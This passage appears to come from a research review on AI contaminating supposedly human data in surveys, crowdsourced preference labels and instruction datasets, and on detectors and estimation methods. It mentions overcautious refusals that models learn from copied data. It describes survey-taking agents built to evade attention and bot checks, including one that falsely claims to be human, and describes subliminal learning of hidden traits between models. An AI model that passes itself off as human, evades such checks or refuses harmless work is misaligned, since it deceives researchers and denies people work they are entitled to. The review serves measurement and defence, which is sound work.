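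A question about whom participants would most like to have dinner with gave some independent support for the view that the 46 people Xu and Malkin flagged had used AI. Sixteen of them named a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other participants. The others often named a relative or a performer. The flagged group also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Those answers may have come from a chatbot or from careless clicking. The flagged participants did worse on a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer correctly, which suggests that at least some of them clicked at random and used AI only for written answers.

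Mechanical Turk had problems with data quality before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which Leib Litman of the survey company CloudResearch showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor data. In 96% of cases they used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, although the studies were meant for Americans. Video interviews confirmed that the workers were people. Xu and Malkin found a similar warning sign: 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. Disabling pasting on Mechanical Turk did not ensure careful answers. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

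On Prolific, by contrast, none of the 50 participants asked not to use AI were flagged. Only four people were flagged without the request, so this is weak evidence that it worked.

### The dispute over survey contamination

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys without a human worker. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model a persona with an age, income, education and home state, keeps a memory of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It named 95.5% of US state capitals when the persona had a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when the persona had not finished high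 school.

Westwood argues that survey researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. Since AI programs that answer surveys are cheap and existing checks don't catch them, unsupervised online surveys may no longer be trustworthy. Westwood believes AI fraud is already occurring but acknowledges having no precise measure of its extent.

In a 2026 letter arguing that contamination was real and substantial, Westwood and Frederick used typing speed and pasting to audit one platform. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the audit put AI assistance at 4.4%, and Westwood and Frederick projected that this would inflate a survey estimate by 2.3 percentage points. Under the mixture formula, a shift of that size requires the AI answers to differ from people's by about 52 points. In a simulation in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026),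 10% assistance instead shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, exactly the loss the formula gives if the experiment doesn't affect a tenth of the answers.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses challenges for surveys but reject the claim that it is an existential threat. They say Westwood conflates people who ask a chatbot for help, agents that take a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform with no human involved. Westwood tested an agent of the second kind. To earn money on Prolific, it would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They add that Westwood and Frederick apparently did not apply routine quality controls before counting, which probably inflated their rate. They also object that Westwood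 withheld the agent's code and that the later letter did not include its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis.

The letter contains no new measurements. Two of its authors, Andrew Gordon and David Rothschild, have ties to Prolific; one works there and the other used to advise it. They also co-wrote the 2023 study that put AI use on Prolific at about 30%, so they have published evidence on both sides. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's articles, rejected the letter.

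An agent that can pass a survey may still be rare on survey platforms, so both sides can be right about what they tested. A debate about behavioural experiments ended similarly. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that odd response times in their Prolific data pointed to bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) replied that unusual timings do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded the point about their data, but showed on video that agents could perform three typical experiments.

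### How common autonomous agents are

In a 2026 study funded by Prolific, Gordon and colleagues used the company's own detector to check survey responses for chatbot use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Gordon suspects the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they showed poor comprehension, whereas real chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. In an earlier test, the detector caught all 125 chatbot responses and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones, but Westwood objected that outsiders cannot examine it.

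In an independent check, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, which most earlier work had not done. They kept the five tests that people almost never failed but commercial AI agents often did. One of these hides an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6.0% of participants on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

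A person who looks up an answer or pastes in text can also fail a test, so a failure doesn't prove that an agent responded. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) concludes from the results that agents are already corrupting survey data. The Mechanical Turk results support this conclusion much better than the Prolific results do. On Mechanical Turk, including the suspect responses raised the mean rating of how ethical it is to use AI in surveys from 1.22 to 2.33.

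Cost has probably helped keep agents rare. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew their tests in full build an agent, which evaded four of the tests every time. Running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. But *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ready-made agents and found that cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Three combined freely downloadable models with free software and ran on a single desktop computer, at no cost beyond the hardware and electricity. Another cost four cents a survey. Each of the nine failed at least one check, though no single check caught them all. Their written answers differed widely from people's, but their numerical ratings did not.

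### From surveys to preference labels

People who build AI systems use these platforms. The raters for *PrivacyAlign*, for example, came from Prolific. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers, mostly in language technology, who had paid crowd workers for written responses. Of these, 58 had collected evaluations of model outputs and 38 had collected training data. Forty-four had noticed workers using language models, and six of those kept the affected responses and treated them no differently.

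For a dataset like that, 1% is a reasonable starting point, but comparing responses differs from the average Prolific study because a rater can paste the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and easily get a verdict. Reading two long explanations of a tax rule closely is as laborious as summarising a medical abstract, so the temptation to use a chatbot may be similar, whereas choosing between two short poems takes less time than pasting them. The 2025 journal version of the Prolific summarising study predicted that workers would soon use models for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't doing so already.

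Pay and length also suggest that AI use is higher in preference labelling than in surveys. Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of AI assistance rose with the payment and with the time a submission took, and preference labelling often pays better and takes longer than a survey. Xu and Malkin found no sign that length mattered, but they compared only a five-minute survey with a ten-minute one. Part of the link with length may be mechanical. A rater who makes 50 comparisons has 50 occasions to consult a chatbot, and a single consultation marks the whole session as assisted even though it affects only one label. AI use could therefore appear in far more sessions without raising *e*. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, daily ChatGPT use was a stronger predictor than pay or length. An increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds, which suggests that raters who know chatbots well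 would use them more.

Existing safeguards offer little protection for labels. Prolific offers researchers a tool that detects AI help from behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, but it works only for free-text questions. A rater who clicks on the response a chatbot chose pastes nothing into the form. Prolific's *100% Human Guarantee* promises double refunds, but only for submissions by AI agents that its own checks flag. It doesn't cover people who consult a chatbot.

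The result depends heavily on which estimate is used. If every assisted submission were a fully copied label, the 1% rate in the linked records would barely change the 70% support for plain answers in the tax example, while Xu and Malkin's rate for Prolific would lower it to 64.8%. At 33%, the lower estimate for the summarising task, the majority would reverse.

None of these studies sampled the contractors who label data for commercial AI developers. Those contractors work under closer supervision than survey takers, and their employers can dismiss them for using AI. They also work in smaller pools, so one person's AI use can affect a larger share of the data. No single worker among the 408 on Prolific could change the total much. In a team of 40, the size that labelled data for InstructGPT, one person who copied every answer from an AI would supply 2.5% of the labels, and more if copying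 let that person work faster.

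## Reports from inside commercial AI training projects

Contractors who rate and write for large AI developers sometimes use chatbots against the rules, and some lose their jobs for it. The clearest account is Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media article based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. All three said that contractors who review others' work may not use AI, and two said that contractors had been fired or "offboarded" for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. One also said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

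OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI training projects. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs [large language models] to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. The evidence for the ban and its enforcement therefore comes from the company as well as from anonymous workers.

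According to one of the documents, a project can include more than 10,000 contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT. If 10,000 contractors all do the same amount of work, one who copies every answer from an AI supplies 0.01% of the labels. AI use would noticeably affect such a dataset only if many contractors did it, or if a few did and worked much faster than the rest.

### The rating task in Project Lily

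*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published a week earlier, described an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A model called Privacy Filter first tries to remove personal information. The contractor then picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Sometimes the contractor also sees a summary of the user's past use of ChatGPT. According to one instruction guide, an excellent reply reflects the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

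Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that raters also check for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". The guidelines forbid ChatGPT from presenting itself as human with phrases like "as a chef, I like to...". Raters flag only obvious factual errors, so most of the task concerns taste and house style, which have no reference answers that could reveal a copied judgment.

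The harm to OpenAI from a rater copying a chatbot's verdict would depend on the part of the task. A model could apply a written ban on emojis as well as a contractor could. But whether a reply sounds natural and warm depends on how people react to it, and a rater who asks ChatGPT is using the product to grade itself. One worker said that the written rules constantly shift and often conflict, which makes even those hard to delegate. A chatbot working from last month's guide would miss any changes made since.

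### How reviewers look for AI use

On OpenAI projects, some contractors review the work of others and are expected to catch AI use. The instructions that Cox obtained forbid them to use GPTZero or any other detection software because "They are not reliable". Veselovsky and colleagues had also found GPTZero unreliable. Reviewers also may not use AI, including the grammar checker Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback.

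Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as frequent em dashes, and work finished very quickly. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious, since this would make AI use easier to hide. In the projects' chat channels, people post examples and ask "Is this AI?". One contractor said the answer is usually yes. But those answers come from colleagues judging by the same kinds of signs, so they don't show how often reviewers wrongly accuse someone.

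Most of these signs are in the wording, so reviewers are more likely to catch a rater who judges each reply carefully and then has a chatbot polish the critique than one who takes every rating from a chatbot but writes the critiques unaided. Taking ratings from a chatbot does more damage to the preference data, but on a project like Lily the only sign of it is speed, which the rater can hide by waiting before submitting.

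Companies also disagree about whether workers may use AI to polish their writing. Mercor's general guidance allows workers to use a chatbot to check grammar and make subtle changes to phrasing, but prohibits them from using one to assess the quality of responses. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* requires all work on its AI training projects to be the worker's own, created without outside AI tools. The company also prohibits using these tools for grammar correction and formatting, and it requires workers to keep their drafts and notes for at least 90 days in case it asks to see them.

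Mercor's general rule distinguishes expressing a judgment from making one, but it is hard to enforce because a polished critique looks much the same whether or not a chatbot also chose the rating. Under a complete ban, the reviewer doesn't have to decide which happened. Drafts are better evidence than style, at least for written work, but a rater who only clicks on a response may have no draft to show. *AI Training & Integrity*, a policy from another data company, iMerit, allows for mistakes by letting people removed for AI use appeal with further information.

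### Scale AI's work for Google

An earlier case involves Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. That year Sam Blum reported in the business magazine *Inc.* on internal documents about Scale's work for Google. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called "Bulba Experts" with authorities in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

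The last phrase seems to refer to written reasoning rather than choices between responses. An assistant trained on demonstrations written by a chatbot can pick up the chatbot's habits without anyone having preferred them. The documents group chatbot text with gibberish as spam, so a count of spam would not show how much came from AI.

Former contractors said that many spammers were paid because catching them all was almost impossible. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work recalled that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the project. The manager also said that Scale ran no background checks and did not verify the degrees that clients required. Contributors who lack the required expertise have a reason to ask a chatbot for answers.

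Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector unrelated to GPTZero. OpenAI's projects later banned this kind of tool. Detectors can miss AI text and flag honest work. Business Insider examined Scale spreadsheets that labelled some workers as cheating and recorded that others had been banned by mistake, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

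A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This reply concerns what Google received, while the contractors were describing what people submitted and were paid for, so both accounts could be largely true. What matters for training is the share of copied labels left after filtering, which neither the documents nor the interviews give. The former manager said there were too few people to track down the spammers, which is a reason to doubt that the filters caught everything.

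### ChatGPT as the standard to beat

In the cases so far, workers broke a rule, but a developer can also bring a model's preferences into the data by telling raters to use that model as their standard. *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (Rollet, 2025), a Business Insider article, reports on documents about Scale's work to improve Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. Its headline quotes the aim as "Make it BETTER than GPT".

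Google had already denied a related allegation in 2023, stating in International Business Times' *Did Bard use ChatGPT data for training?* that "Bard is not trained on data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT" (ShareGPT is a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations). The denial is compatible with the later documents, because the structure of ChatGPT's answers can enter the training data without their text. A contractor can read ChatGPT's answer to a question, notice that it opens with a direct reply and ends with a list, and then write or choose a Bard answer that does the same.

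In the mixture formula, *e* is zero here because no rater copied a verdict. The instruction changes *h*, the rate at which people themselves choose a response. Suppose 70% of raters would choose the plain explanation of a tax rule if they saw only Bard's two drafts. If they first see a long, formatted ChatGPT answer as the standard to beat, the plain draft may look thin and its support may fall to 55%. A search for AI use would find nothing, since everyone followed the instructions, but the labels would still depend partly on a model because a different ChatGPT answer would have produced different choices.

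The comparison could also improve the raters' judgment. A rater who sees that ChatGPT's answer omits an exception to the tax rule may notice the same omission in Bard's. The word "better" also lets raters reject the other model's habits. Which effect is stronger depends on whether raters use ChatGPT's answer as a template or look for faults in it to avoid. Testing this would require comparing raters' choices with and without that answer.

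### Pay, time limits and the risk of dismissal

Pay on some OpenAI assignments exceeds $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Low pay is therefore not the only possible motive for using AI. One Lily worker called the job "very rote", and the contractor who shared the termination letter said they had "felt no joy in the work" and needed "a little boost".

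The form of payment matters as well as the amount. Suppose a comparison takes 15 minutes to do honestly and 5 minutes with a chatbot. At a fixed $10 per comparison, a rater who copies the chatbot's answer earns $120 an hour instead of $40. With hourly pay, copying saves effort but earns no extra money unless the employer rewards speed.

Time limits can create the same pressure under hourly pay. A September 2025 *Guardian* article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater of Google's AI whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 per task. The rater had to read, check and score responses of about 500 words each. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at an ordinary speed, so the shorter limit leaves time to read a response but much less time to check its facts, and a chatbot can offer a quick answer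 to a factual question.

Contributors to Outlier, a platform that Scale owns, told Nieman Lab that they spend much of their time fact-checking, and one said of science and mathematics, "I look it up". Even an ordinary search can show a rater AI-written text, since Google often places an AI-written answer at the top of the page. The greater risk is that a rater who has a chatbot open to check a date also asks it which response is better.

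Dismissal is the main deterrent, and its strength depends on how much future income a worker would lose. In the example with a fixed price, copying one comparison saves ten minutes, worth about $6.70 at the honest rate. For someone who expects to earn another $8,000 on the project, the saving isn't worth the risk if more than one copied comparison in 1,200 leads to dismissal. Someone with $400 left to earn could accept a risk of up to one in 60. The deterrent is therefore weaker on short projects and where dismissed workers can easily return under another identity.

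AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in worker accounts. Account owners based in the United States or Europe hire people elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, to do the work, and the two split the wage. The hidden worker earns less for each task and so gains more from working fast, while the company would close the owner's account. The arrangement also weakens any claim that the labels represent a particular group of people, even if the hidden worker never uses a chatbot.

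### From dismissals to a rate

The reports establish that some contractors use AI on commercial projects and that companies punish it, but not how common it is. On a hypothetical project with 10,000 contractors, if 500 use AI and reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly accuse 1% of the others, the company dismisses 495 people. If 2,000 use AI and reviewers catch only 20% of them, with the same false accusation rate, it dismisses 480. The totals are almost the same, although AI use is four times as common in the second case.

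Even an accurate count of dismissals would not show how many labels were made with AI, because a worker may be dismissed after pasting in one AI-written critique or after copying AI ratings for a year. The word "offboarded" is also ambiguous. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* uses it for contracts that end normally as well as for removals over policy violations or poor performance. The workers who speak to journalists are also unlikely to be representative, since those with a grievance have more reason to talk and those who use AI undetected have good reason to stay silent.

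The effect on a trained model is even harder to determine. Cox connects the dismissals with model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get progressively worse. International Business Times cautions that the account does not prove collapse in OpenAI's systems. A copied rating also affects training differently from generated text, because it changes which responses the reward model scores highly. Human ratings are also only one influence on the finished product. When Fortune (2023) reported on the raters who worked on Bard, Google said that it also used other methods to improve its AI.

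A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst response. Neither practice involves AI, so a search for chatbot use would miss both. Random choices weaken the preference signal, while deliberately bad ones reverse it, so that if people's tastes changed, those labels would change in the opposite direction. On a pair where 70% of people prefer A, contractors who reject whichever response they prefer would pick A 30% of the time. If they supplied 1% of the labels, support for A would fall by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.65 if the same share were copied from the chatbot in the tax example.

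The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people rate responses too. A developer could test this by training one reward model with the suspect labels and another without them, then comparing which responses each scores higher. None of the reports includes such a test.

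## Model-written text in datasets described as human

Publishers describe several public datasets for training assistants as written by human volunteers or employees. Outsiders can search these datasets for copied text, which they cannot do with a company's private training data. No published audit gives a firm figure for how much of the text in these public datasets came from a model, and the usual detection methods are least reliable on this kind of text.

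### OpenAssistant Conversations

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher et al., 2023) describes the project's dataset as "human-generated, human-annotated". More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to its 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The researchers count 8,576 of the messages (5%) as synthetic and the other 152,867 as "human-submitted". A person can submit text that a model wrote, so people wrote at most 152,867 of the messages.

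Some volunteers wrote prompts, others replied in the role of the assistant, and others ranked competing replies. The replies served as demonstrations for a model to imitate, and the rankings trained a reward model. A pasted ChatGPT answer could enter the data both as a demonstration and as a ranked reply. If volunteers honestly ranked it above shorter human-written replies, the reward model would learn to favour ChatGPT's style, even though people had made all the rankings.

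The project's guidelines prohibited pasting text from other sources, including ChatGPT, "without editing". Read literally, this allowed a volunteer to paste a ChatGPT answer and change a few sentences. Volunteers earned points and places on a leaderboard instead of money, and a progress bar under the text box encouraged longer messages. A small number of people contributed a large part of the dataset, so one person who often pasted model text could have supplied many messages.

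Some volunteers posted answers copied from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and deleted their contributions. They also deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model" and encouraged volunteers to vote down generic replies. They acknowledged that these measures could not remove all model-written text, and they did not report how many people they banned or messages they deleted.

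### Dolly and the openly model-written datasets

The software company Databricks released Dolly 2.0 in April 2023. Tech Brew (2023) reported that the company was presenting it as the first open model of its kind trained on human-generated data and available for commercial use. According to Willison, in *Free Dolly*, about 5,000 employees had written 15,000 pairs of requests and responses. Databricks told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. This rule was stricter than OpenAssistant's because it made no exception for edited text. The average employee also wrote only about three pairs, so one person copying from a chatbot would have affected the dataset less, unless that person wrote far more than average. But the rule doesn't show that employees followed it, and nobody has published a count of the pairs that came from a chatbot.

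Other developers used model-written answers openly. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models*. Conversations from ShareGPT became a popular source of training data, according to *Self-Judge* (2024). *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired requests that people had typed into chatbots with answers from freely downloadable models.

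| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Model-written share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (both releases) | Volunteers | Volunteers | Unknown |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | Unknown |
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5, from a few human examples | GPT-3.5 | All |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | All |
| The 2025 dataset | Chatbot users | Freely downloadable models | All |

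A developer can account for ChatGPT's influence on Alpaca or ShareGPT because the extent of that influence is clear. To do the same for OpenAssistant and Dolly, the developer would first have to find the copied answers.

### Searching for telltale phrases

The simplest audit is to search for phrases that people seldom write, such as "as an AI language model". Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often such phrases appear in text known to be model-written. They used DetectRL, a benchmark with about 14,000 texts from each of four models. After reading a sample, they wrote search patterns for refusals, openings like "Here is", and words repeated from the prompt.

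The patterns matched 98.5% of the texts from Claude-instant but only 2% of those from ChatGPT. Most of the ChatGPT matches were for words such as "abstract" or "article", which can also appear in human writing. Without those matches, the rate falls to 0.16%. If volunteers had pasted in 1,000 ChatGPT answers like these, a search for the patterns would have found between 2 and 20. It would find even fewer in OpenAssistant's released data, because the organisers had already deleted messages with the best-known phrases.

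Human-written text can also produce a match. OpenAssistant's volunteers were playing the part of an assistant, and the guidelines asked them to warn anyone with a medical or legal question that "as a language model" the assistant could be wrong. A volunteer who followed this guideline would have written almost the same phrase that the organisers' filter looked for. The filter also looked for mentions of a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, which are better evidence of copying because a volunteer had less reason to invent a cutoff.

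### Detectors and expert readers

Trained detectors learn the difference between human and AI text from many examples of each, and the best ones now make very few errors on long, unedited text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did as well as Pangram with only a written prompt. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors using 495 human passages from before ChatGPT's release, and The Decoder reported the results.

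People can also be good at detecting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about one article. Readers without that experience did little better than chance, which suggests that OpenAssistant's volunteers could not reliably vote down copied replies.

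| Test | Method | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 articles (2025) | Majority of five experienced readers | 99.3% | 0% |
| 60 of the same articles | Inexperienced readers, on average | 57% | 52% |
| 300 articles (2025) | Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 articles (2025) | Binoculars, an open-source detector | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Epoch AI's passages (2026) | Pangram and GPTZero | At least 99.3% | 0% |
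| Epoch AI's passages (2026) | Originality.ai | At least 99.3% | 3.8% |
| 36,427 documents (2026) | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0% |
| 36,427 documents (2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% |

Results depend heavily on the detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, BFI, 2025) reports that an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text in some genres. Even good detectors disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written.

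An audit's result also depends on how the auditor counts uncertain verdicts. Pangram and GPTZero label some documents "mixed". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

Detectors can also flag human writing that a model has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after a model lightly edited them. Those flags are correct if the goal is to find any use of AI. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) counts flags on lightly polished human writing as false positives, which is more appropriate if the goal is to determine whether a volunteer supplied the content.

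OpenAssistant's text also differs from the text in these tests in length and style. The documents in Desai and colleagues' study averaged 751 words, and Xu and Malkin warn that detectors are less reliable on short answers. For *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models continue the same human-written openings. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, and the other had also been trained as an assistant. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but 9.2% of the others, so it responds mainly to the style of an assistant. OpenAssistant asked its volunteers to write in much the same style, with polite wording, formatting, and at least two viewpoints on matters of opinion. The false-positive rate on such writing could be higher than on news or fiction, but none of these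 tests measured it.

Auditors can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing new text with similar text from before 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* did this with research abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero's rate rose from zero to 8.9%. The rise could reflect AI use, a change in how people write, or both. OpenAssistant has no earlier text to compare because its volunteers began writing when ChatGPT was already popular. Older online answers aren't a close match because the people who wrote them weren't asked to sound like an AI assistant.

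Experienced readers could check a sample of messages for model-written text. At the $2 per text that Russell and colleagues paid, having five readers judge 1,000 messages would cost $10,000. The readers would still need to be tested on assistant-style text written by people. Individual skill also varies, and one of the five experienced readers in that study caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro.

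### Correcting a low estimate

When copying is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce most of the flags. Let *p* be the true share of AI text, *s* the share of AI text that a detector catches, and *u* the share of human text that it wrongly flags. The share of all texts it flags is

$$f = s\,p + u\,(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

Suppose volunteers copied 100 of 10,000 answers, so the true share is 1%. A detector with Originality.ai's error rates in Epoch AI's test would flag 99 of the copied answers and 376 of the human ones. The flag rate would be 4.75%, almost five times the true share, and about four in five flags would be false. The correction subtracts 0.038 from 0.0475 and divides by 0.955, which gives 1%.

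The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Epoch AI's 3.8% error rate comes from 19 errors in 495 passages, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2.5% and 5.9%. The corrected share of AI text is 2.3% if the error rate is 2.5%, but negative if it is 5.9%, in which case the flags provide no evidence of copying.

A detector with no recorded false positives still needs to be tested on a large sample. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or 59 false flags in this example. Zero errors in the 9,687 human documents that Desai and colleagues used lowers that limit to about 0.03%, or three false flags. A detector that accurate could measure 1% copying if the volunteers wrote like the people in the test. If their assistant-like style triggered the detector 1% of the time, the estimated copying rate would roughly double.

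The best solution would be to measure *u* on answers that volunteers wrote under supervision, using the same guidelines. Xu and Malkin tried something similar for surveys, randomly assigning 88 students to use a chatbot or not. Unlike online workers, the supervised students seldom visited other websites during the survey, and some handed in long chatbot answers without shortening them, which made the copying easy to see. A detector tested only on such answers would seem more accurate than it is.

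### Style, refusals and mistaken identity

An assistant trained on copied ChatGPT answers can pick up the polished phrasing, regular structure and hedging that make assistants recognisable. A developer who uses the data to learn how people explain things would partly be learning how ChatGPT explains them.

Models can pick up refusals in the same way, and the number of refusals in the data depends on which model people copied. Dingfelder and Riess's patterns matched refusals in 1,703 of the texts from Google's PaLM, 448 from Claude-instant and 6 from ChatGPT. A model that imitates such text may refuse requests that its own developer considers harmless.

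According to The Decoder's article on ChatGPT data, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also argued that copied answers can lead a model to make things up. If a large model's answers contain facts that a smaller model never learned, training the smaller model on those answers teaches it to respond whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. But human answers can have the same effect if they include obscure facts that a volunteer looked up, so this harm depends more on an answer's content than on who wrote it.

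A model may even misidentify its maker. Z1kk reported in *The Hugging Chat AI Linked me to openai.com* that HuggingChat, a chatbot built on an OpenAssistant model, told a user to visit openai.com and read more on "our website or blog". A staff member guessed that the model's training was the cause. Volunteers may have copied answers from ChatGPT, but the incident doesn't establish this, because OpenAssistant also trained some models on openly model-written data. For one of these models, about 30% of the examples came from two other datasets with model-written answers. Members of the project argued about using data derived from OpenAI's models in a public discussion called *Alpaca in dataset*.

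Similar confusion still occurs between newer models. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written each story or article in a set. It was right for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers trained some models on the output of others.

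### Subliminal learning

A reader could in principle notice all of these traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that models can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before training.

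Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same trained weights. Telling the teacher to love cats slightly changes the probability it gives to every number. When an identical model learns to reproduce those probabilities, the same internal adjustments also move it towards the teacher's other behaviour. If the student starts from different weights, the adjustments that reproduce the numbers may have nothing to do with cats, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in that case.

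Later experiments weakened this condition but did not remove it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models whose training histories could be compared. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and their training text came in a different order, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few students gained much more, up to 61 points.

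The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a model to favour wolves while its prompt described it as Qwen, a model from Alibaba. In their best run, it named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

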